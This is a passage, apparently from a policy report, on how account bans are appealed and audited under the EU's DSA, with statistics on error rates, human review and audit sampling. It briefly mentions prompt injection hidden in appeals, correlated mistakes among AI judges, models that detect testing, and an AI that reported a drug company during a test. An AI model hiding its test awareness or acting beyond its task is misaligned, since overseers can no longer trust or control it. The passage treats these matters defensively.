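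Meta has been more responsive to journalists. It frequently lifted bans when the BBC asked about them, according to a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline. This shows that Meta can find and review an account when it wants to, but not that most bans are wrong, because journalists tend to choose the most sympathetic cases.

Platforms have complaints about the system too. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026), written from the perspective of an industry group, points out that users pay nothing and platforms pay for each dispute even when they win, which rewards the outside bodies for handling as many cases as possible. It also describes a laboratory game in which the possibility of outside review made the people playing the platform decide more accurately. In that game the rulings were binding and users paid a fee, refunded if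 they won, but the European system has neither feature in practice.

A fee would discourage weak complaints, but also good ones from people who have just lost their income. Binding rulings would help wrongly banned users more, although critics worried that they would turn private bodies into courts. The payment system could also tempt a body to favour users to attract more of them. The Centre's suspension cases show little sign of this, as it sided with the platform about two thirds of the time once it had seen the evidence.

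### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform bans 10,000 accounts. The owners of 200 appeal, and the platform reverses 60 of those bans. The reversal rate is 30%, but the share of all bans that were wrong could be much lower or much higher.

If the platform decided all 200 appeals correctly, at least 60 of the 10,000 bans were wrong, or 0.6%. Nobody has checked the other 9,800. The total number of wrongful bans depends on what share of the wrongly banned people appealed:

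wrongful bans = 60 / share of wrongly banned people who appealed

| Share who appealed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 300 | 3% |
| 5% | 1,200 | 12% |
| 2% | 3,000 | 30% |

The last row assumes that innocent people appeal no more often than everyone else. They probably appeal more often, since they have a better case and spammers can open new accounts. But nobody can calculate the true share from the appeal figures.

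Even the 0.6% minimum depends on reviewers deciding appeals correctly. If a lenient reviewer restored 20 accounts that deserved their bans, only 40 of the 60 reversals would correct wrongful bans. A harsh reviewer would leave innocent people banned and make the original software look more accurate. A platform could therefore lower its reversal rate just by refusing more appeals.

### People who never appeal

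Some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms do little to tell users about outside bodies that hear appeals. The notice of a decision may also go to an email account that the user can't open, especially if the same company has locked it. Others miss a deadline, don't write well in any of the available languages, or assume that nobody will read their appeal. Someone falsely accused of child exploitation may not want to describe the accusation to another stranger.

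Until at least March 2026, the Centre couldn't hear disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, two areas where some of the most damaging mistakes occur. By November, 29% of its eligible Irish disputes concerned child exploitation and abuse, so it now seems to take at least some of these cases.

Users who appeal repeatedly can also lose the ability to have their complaints considered. EU law lets platforms stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded ones, and YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions on this ground in the second half of 2025. Many of those users may well have been spammers. But YouTube's software might not distinguish people affected by its repeated errors from people who complain about everything.

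Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed fraud findings that people had not appealed and reversed about 70% of them. Such evidence about people who don't appeal is rare. If the agency had taken the lack of an appeal as agreement, it would have kept counting the people in those reversed cases as fraudsters.

Health insurance shows a similar pattern. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that patients in private Medicare plans appealed only 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that patients appealed. More than a few of the patients who did not appeal would probably have won, even if their cases were weaker.

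### What a human reviewer adds

Human review means that a person examines the evidence and can change the outcome, but even then people often fail to correct software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, they graded about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded only about 20% correctly, and even the most experienced got fewer than half right.

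An employee who opens an appeal and sees that software has labelled the account "child exploitation" is in a similar position. The employee may also fear restoring a real offender much more than leaving an innocent person banned.

Reviewers don't always defer to the software. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with other information about the family, including what the caller had alleged, which a reviewer who sees only a score and a label can't do.

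Adding a person doesn't reliably improve decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to help when the people were already better than the AI. For account appeals, this suggests using people where they can get information the software didn't have, such as why a father photographed his child, and not just to confirm a score.

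A company can make reviewers less likely to defer to the software by hiding its verdict until they have reached their own view. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind on 199 people. The designs made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice than explanations alone did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Reviewers with a daily quota would probably dislike them too.

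Reviewers also need enough time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had already marked the claims for refusal, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the article's portrayal of the system. Doctors can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so their signatures added very little protection.

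Reviewing this many complaints properly takes a large staff. If a reviewer works 900 hours in half a year and spends one minute on each complaint, TikTok would need about 285 reviewers for the complaints it reported. At 20 minutes each, it would need about 5,700. Reviewers could reasonably spend a minute on a deleted comment and 20 minutes on a closed account, but a company that measures them by the number of cases they finish will discourage this.

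Support staff who have time to talk to a user may still lack the power to help. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes PRAZZLE Arts, a platform for artists run from Hamburg, whose Instagram page Meta disabled without a specific explanation. Its founder paid for premium subscriptions to reach Meta's human support staff, but the one person she managed to speak to couldn't help her. Meta later made the ban permanent.

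The same article describes Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin who lost his Facebook account and then the Instagram accounts linked to it. When he clicked the appeal link, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any.

According to Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026), Meta has agreed to let EU users explain their appeals in a text box and attach up to three files. The European Commission had objected that users couldn't attach documents, for example to prove that a Facebook page was theirs. It made the commitments binding on November 30, 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). This should help people whose case depends on a fact that Meta doesn't know. But the commitments don't settle who will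 read the files, and Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain what part automation will play.

An employee who reviews appeals has a reason to leave mistakes alone if they report to the team that built the detector, or if their bonus depends on agreeing with earlier decisions. A separate appeals team would reduce this pressure. The company could also check that team's work by having someone else decide a random sample of its cases again.

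### Appeals decided by AI

AI could make appeals much faster. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to issue a decision, while an AI model could answer within minutes. At the $25 a day used in the earlier example of a hold, a 65-day wait would cost an innocent owner $1,625. The model could also read a long account history that a human reviewer with a quota would skip, and do so in dozens of languages.

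There is some evidence that AI can apply rules more consistently than people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, but the model followed precedent regardless. A banned user might welcome that consistency, unless their case called for an exception.

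Meta's and Coinbase's own figures don't show whether AI decides account appeals correctly. Meta's error figures cover posts rather than accounts, and Coinbase's figures measure speed. Neither company has published a test in which independent experts and the AI decided the same account appeals.

The main danger is that the appeal system repeats the mistakes of the software that imposed the ban. Suppose 1,000 innocent people and 1,000 real violators appeal, and the appeal system rejects all the violators. If it also wrongly rejects 10% of the innocent people, 100 of them stay banned and the reversal rate is 45%. If it repeats the software's mistakes and wrongly rejects 60%, 600 stay banned and the reversal rate falls to 20%, which would make the original bans look more accurate.

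Having another company's model review appeals may not catch the first model's mistakes, since models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. More capable models may make fewer mistakes and still be poor at catching each other's.

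Ströbele Romero asked Meta in October whether it guaranteed human oversight of appeals, and how an appeal could work if the system that imposed the ban also decided the appeal. Meta didn't answer those questions, despite its promise in March to keep people involved in such appeals.

An appeal decided by AI is more likely to correct a mistake if it considers new evidence. A model that rechecks the same photograph may well repeat the error, but a letter from the child's doctor could change the result. The new text box and attachments could therefore improve Meta's automated appeals, even if no person reads what users submit.

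Appeals also give dishonest users a place to hide instructions to the model. At the success rates in the public competition described earlier, someone who appealed the bans on 1,000 spam accounts would get between 5 and 85 back. The company could limit this by using software to check appeals for hidden instructions and by keeping restored accounts on probation.

A sensible compromise would let AI grant appeals but not refuse them. If the AI granted 30% of appeals within minutes, staff would have to read only the other 70%, and no innocent person would permanently lose an account because two similar models made the same mistake. The company would need an exception for threats and other serious dangers, where wrongly restoring an account could hurt someone. It should also hide the AI's assessment from the staff who read the remaining appeals, or they may simply agree with it.

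## How can compliance be audited?

An appeal covers one decision, and only if the customer complains. An audit can also cover decisions that nobody challenged, but auditors need standards clear enough to pass or fail each action. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), for example, requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defined as 72 hours. Its auditor, the accounting firm EY, used Facebook's definition and had agreed in its contract not to interpret the law, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Three days is quick, but a platform that chose 30 days might have passed the same way. Someone other than the company should therefore set the deadline.

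### Six checks and the record they need

The standards in the earlier sections can become six checks on each serious action.

| Check | The action passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The probability of wrongdoing was above the threshold for that action | Software closes an account at 60% when closure requires 91% |
| Milder measure | The record explains why the next milder measure would not have stopped the harm | A bank freezes every account over one suspicious cheque |
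| Notice | The customer learned the rule, the facts and how to appeal by the time the action began | The message says only that the account broke "our rules" |
| Approval | Before a closure, a person with the power to refuse it examined the evidence | An employee approves closures in batches without opening them |
| Appeal | Someone new to the case decided it by the deadline | The deadline passes and the account stays locked |
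| Restoration | The customer got back access, data, money and linked accounts, and the company withdrew any warnings it had sent to others | The login works, but the emails are gone |

No single law requires all six. Some also need exceptions, such as a delayed notice when the law forbids a bank from revealing a report of money laundering. The company should record the reason for each exception, and the auditor should count the exceptions to check that they haven't become routine.

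An auditor can run these checks only if each action leaves a record containing:

- the account, the action, its start time and its planned end
- the evidence as it stood at that moment, including anything in the customer's favour
- the score, the threshold, and the versions of the software and policy in use
- the milder measures considered and the reasons for rejecting them
- the exact notice and when the company delivered it
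- who approved the action, what they opened and how long they spent on it
- each appeal, what the customer submitted, who decided it and when
- what the company restored, when, and what it could not restore

For an AI agent, the record must also include the agent's instructions, every tool it called and what each tool returned. The agent's explanation isn't enough, because agents can give coherent reasons for wrong decisions. Separate software should write the record before the action takes effect, and the agent should be unable to edit the record.

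EU law already requires a statement of reasons, which covers part of this record but doesn't have to include the score, the threshold or the name of the person who approved the action.

### Re-examining a random sample

An action can pass all six checks and still penalize an innocent person, since even a 91% threshold allows some mistakes. To estimate how many, an auditor can pick past actions at random and have experienced reviewers decide those cases again without seeing the original verdict. Unlike a reversal rate, this estimate covers people who never appealed.

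The EU's audit rules require auditors to justify the size of their sample and how they chose it, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025). Outside researchers often have to use whatever data they can get. The data feed researchers used to study X, for instance, left out banned accounts.

Suppose reviewers find no mistakes in 300 random closures. If 1% of all closures were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If n random cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

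An upper limit of 1% on the error rate can still allow a great deal of harm. Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, and 1% of those is 249,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 cases and finding no errors.

Estimating the error rate, as opposed to capping it, also takes a larger sample. If reviewers find 20 errors in 2,000 cases, the estimate is 1%, and the 95% margin of error is:

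1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0044

If a random sample of about 2,000 cases gives a rate of 1%, the margin of error is about ±0.4 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 0.6% and 1.4%. The margin hardly depends on how many accounts the company has. At 20 minutes per case, the review would take about 670 hours, which a large platform could easily staff.

The auditor should sample each kind of action separately. If 98% of a bank's actions are short holds and the rest are account closures, a random sample of 300 will contain only about six closures, too few to draw reliable conclusions about them.

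Reviewers also make mistakes, and when the system is rarely wrong, their mistakes can outnumber the system's. If 1% of account closures are wrong, and reviewers object to all of those and to 2% of the correct ones, they will report an error rate of about 3%. Having two people review each case separately, and a third settle disagreements, reduces this problem.

Sometimes nobody can establish whether a customer broke the rules. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that even platforms struggle to build a perfectly labelled sample, partly because people disagree about what breaks the rules. In such cases, an auditor can report a range. If reviewers find six clear mistakes in 300 cases and can't decide another 12, between 2% and 6% of the sample was decided wrongly. Most of the six checks don't depend on whether the customer broke the rules. For example, an auditor can tell whether a notice named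 a rule without knowing whether the customer broke it.

The same sample can test whether the scores were calibrated. If reviewers clear a third of the accounts that the software scored at 95%, those accounts didn't really meet a 91% threshold.

### Errors that averages hide

A low overall error rate can hide a high one for a particular group. Suppose a platform has 100,000 innocent users who write in Danish and 100,000 who write in Greek. It suspends 1,000 Danish accounts and 5,000 Greek ones, and 10% of the suspensions in each language are wrong. The software seems equally accurate in both, but it has wrongly suspended 0.1% of the innocent Danish users and 0.5% of the innocent Greek users. An auditor should report both the share of suspensions that are wrong and the share of innocent users who lose their accounts.

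Comparing error rates between groups requires large samples. If 1% of suspensions are wrongful in one group and 2% in another, an auditor needs about 2,300 cases from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 300 cases from each, the auditor would expect three errors in one group and six in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The auditor may also not know who belongs to which group. Banks often don't record customers' ethnicity, and *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) found that the EU's public database of moderation decisions has no field for a post's language. One solution is to give the software the same case twice, changing only the name or dialect. If the decision changes repeatedly, the auditor has found unequal treatment without collecting anyone's personal details.

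Average restoration times hide long waits. Suppose a company wrongly suspends 100 people and restores 60 accounts after one day, 30 after five days and 10 after 90 days. The median is one day, but 10 people waited three months and may have lost a business or a home. Someone whose account is never restored doesn't count towards the median, so a company could improve its figure by giving up on the hardest cases. A better measure is the share of all wrongly suspended people who are still locked out after one, seven, 30 and 90 days.

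### Testing the system directly

Auditors can plant test accounts that they know in advance are innocent. An auditor could have uploaded chessboards and Minecraft screenshots to Discord from such accounts, then timed how long Discord took to send a notice, decide an appeal and restore the account. This could have exposed the bug behind Discord's wrongful bans. Replaying the images through the matching software alone would have missed the bug, because the bug affected what happened after the match.

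Holznagel reports that testers sent platforms large numbers of complaints about illegal content under an earlier German law and watched how the platforms responded. He saw no sign of such broad testing in the first DSA audits. EY's report, for example, describes inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirmed receipt of complaints.

Test accounts are a poor way to measure rare mistakes. If software wrongly suspends 1% of innocent accounts, there is a 61% chance that it will suspend none of 50 innocent test accounts. New test accounts also lack the history of an account that has been open for fifteen years. At a bank, a few senior employees would have to help the auditor get past the identity checks, without telling the fraud team which accounts were tests.

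Replaying past cases shows how a new version of the system would have decided them, without affecting any customers. Before Britain's tax authority moved the payroll check to the end of its child benefit process, it could have rerun the pilot without that check. This would have shown that more eligible families would lose payments, but not how many, because the authority also changed other parts of the scheme.

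When an auditor replays past cases through a system, the system must see only the information available at the time. A later police report, for example, would make the case much too easy. The correct answers must also come from a source other than the system's own past decisions. If a company treats every ban without a successful appeal as correct, new software will score well for repeating old mistakes. Language models can give different answers to the same case, so the auditor should run each case several times.

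An auditor can test an AI agent's choices in a simulated bank, where the agent can request documents, hold a payment, ask a colleague, freeze an account or close it. The cases should be ambiguous, such as a landlord with many payers, a merchant whose login a thief is using, or a damning memo that a rival may have forged. Many of the suspects should be innocent, unlike in the test where Claude reported a drug company. The auditor can change one fact at a time and see whether the agent looks for more evidence, chooses the mildest adequate measure and truthfully records what it did.

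Simulations show how an agent can fail but not how often it will fail with real customers. The agent may handle one scenario well and a slightly different one badly, so an auditor should not count 300 clean runs of one scenario as 300 independent cases. Models can also detect that someone is testing them. An auditor should therefore compare the simulation results with a random sample of the agent's real actions.

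### What the EU's audits found

Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. Under the European Commission's rules, each audit period must start no later than the end of the previous one, so a platform can't choose to have only its best months audited. The first reports came out in late 2024.

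KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round of audits, which covered 23 services, with the first. KPMG carries out some of these audits itself. Auditors reached fewer negative conclusions overall (6%, compared with 11% in the first round), but more on two duties that matter to people who lose accounts.

| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
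|---|---|---|
| Giving users a reasoned statement when restricting them | 26% | 5% |
| Telling users the outcome of a complaint promptly | 15% | 24% |
| Deciding suspensions for repeated illegal posts or baseless complaints case by case | 10% | 19% |

There are so few services that the 2025 figures represent only about five platforms for complaints and four for suspensions, and some platforms in the second round had never been audited before. The reasons are more informative than the percentages. Some platforms answered complaints late, or restricted the underlying content or account data too early. Others had no working process for warning users before suspending them, or couldn't keep track of repeat offenders.

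Google objects that a single negative conclusion makes the overall verdict on a service negative, even if the problem was an isolated event or poor paperwork. In response to its audit, Google (2025) said it had met 94% of the audited obligations. The objection is fair, but a high percentage can also mislead. A platform could meet 94% of its obligations and fail the ones on complaints and suspensions, so readers need the result for each obligation.

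Platforms must enforce their own terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, which is the duty most relevant to ordinary bans. According to KPMG, all the audited platforms did so, but the auditors mostly relied on procedures and controls they had examined under other articles. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35% of the few bans it could examine. Both findings could be right, because a platform can have sound written procedures and still ban the wrong people.

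Auditors have also avoided judging the software itself, though a user banned by it would reasonably expect an audit to cover it. Holznagel quotes EY's audit of YouTube as offering no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other audits.

In Facebook's first audit, EY gave no opinion on two of the most relevant duties, explaining restrictions properly and giving users access to a complaints system, because the Commission was investigating. EY argued that the Commission might have important evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for withholding an opinion on these grounds and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor worried about contradicting the Commission could still publish its test results and leave the legal conclusion open.

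### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Platforms choose and pay their auditors. The law bars conflicts of interest and limits how long an auditor can work for the same platform (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*), but an auditor may still fear losing a client.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to reach negative conclusions about how a platform managed the risks of its service. X declined to follow its recommendations on managing those risks, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, a member of an industry group that advises auditors to withhold many opinions on matters under investigation. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, calls the switch conspicuous, although the law allows it.

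*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025) gives no opinion on ten obligations under investigation. According to the report, X reported no cases between August 2024 and June 2025 under the rules on suspending people who frequently post obviously illegal material. BDO therefore checked only the design of X's procedures for these suspensions, not how they worked in practice. X presumably banned many people under its own terms in that period, but the rules don't clearly cover such bans.

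A paid auditor can still give a critical rating more than once. FTI recently rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Platforms had not yet published all the 2026 reports when that article appeared on December 1.

A regulator could reduce the financial pressure on auditors by choosing the auditor and billing the company. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has a similar power. To help it investigate a company, it can require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom it appoints or approves. The company pays, but it can't simply pick a more lenient expert. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) compares this arrangement with the EU's annual audits.

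### The DSA Transparency Database

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without users' personal details, to a public EU database. Anyone can search it, so outsiders can check some aspects of compliance without waiting for an auditor.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million of these records from the second half of 2025 with eight platforms' own reports, which should match them. The table shows how many millions of actions some of the platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

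| Platform | In the database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

Trujillo and colleagues suspect that different teams within the same company produce the two sets of figures and interpret the rules differently. X, for instance, submits only its decisions about illegal content to the database. The gaps make the database unusable for counting how many decisions YouTube or X made, but they don't prove that any company hid wrongful bans.

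The records are also unreliable about whether a person was involved, so a banned user can't use them to find out whether software acted alone. X marked nearly all of its records as free of automation yet dated practically all of those decisions to the day the user posted the content, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but labeled no database records as fully automated.

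The DSA Transparency Database describes account bans particularly badly. It has no proper category for them, and Meta filed more than three quarters of its records as "other", with the label "account". TikTok recorded a mass suspension of accounts in May 2024, but the reasons it gave were so generic that Shahi, Tessa and colleagues couldn't tell what had prompted it (*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, 2025). Records can also arrive late. In the second half of 2025, the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X, too long to spot a faulty wave of bans while it is happening.

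Platforms must now publish accuracy figures for their automated tools. Facebook reported a precision of 96%. If that held for all 172 million actions in its report, nearly 7 million would be mistakes. YouTube reported that its tools caught 0.15% of violations in users' content but 99.96% in advertisements, so it probably calculated the two figures differently. An auditor can't compare the companies' figures without knowing how each company decided what counted as a mistake.

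The Commission introduced standard templates to make the platforms' reports comparable, and the first reports to use them appeared in February 2026. The Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a meeting on December 2 at which platforms and regulators discussed data quality and inconsistencies between the database and the reports. The platforms said they were willing to cooperate on publishing the most accurate data possible. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that software should reject reports that don't follow the template. This would catch missing fields but not false entries, which an auditor could find only by comparing a sample of records with the company's internal files.

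### Secrecy, privacy and gaming

Companies worry that an audit will reveal their fraud rules to criminals. An auditor can inspect the rules in confidence and publish only the error rates and failed checks. A regulator could also require a company to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its thresholds in advance, so that the auditor can tell if the company has changed them before the audit. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the thresholds themselves. Confidential reports of money laundering are harder to audit, because the law may prevent a private auditor from seeing them. The bank's regulator may have to check those cases itself.

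To audit a ban, reviewers may also have to read someone's private messages or look at photographs of their children. Giving reviewers a sample of 2,000 cases exposes far fewer people than handing over the whole archive, and they can work on the company's own systems without taking copies. Only a body with legal authority to view suspected child abuse images should review them. Privacy limits how long a company should keep its records, but the company should not delete them until the customer's time to appeal has passed and the next audit is over.

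A company can make its figures look better by, for example, hiding the appeal form, so that fewer people appeal and it reverses fewer bans. Auditors can get around this by reviewing a random sample of all bans, whether or not anyone appealed them, and can use test accounts to see how hard the form is to find. The company could also count the people who open the form but never finish it.

If regulators count suspensions, a company can also easily evade the count by calling them "security checks", even when they last for months. Auditors should therefore measure how long customers go without their money or their account, whatever the company calls the restriction.
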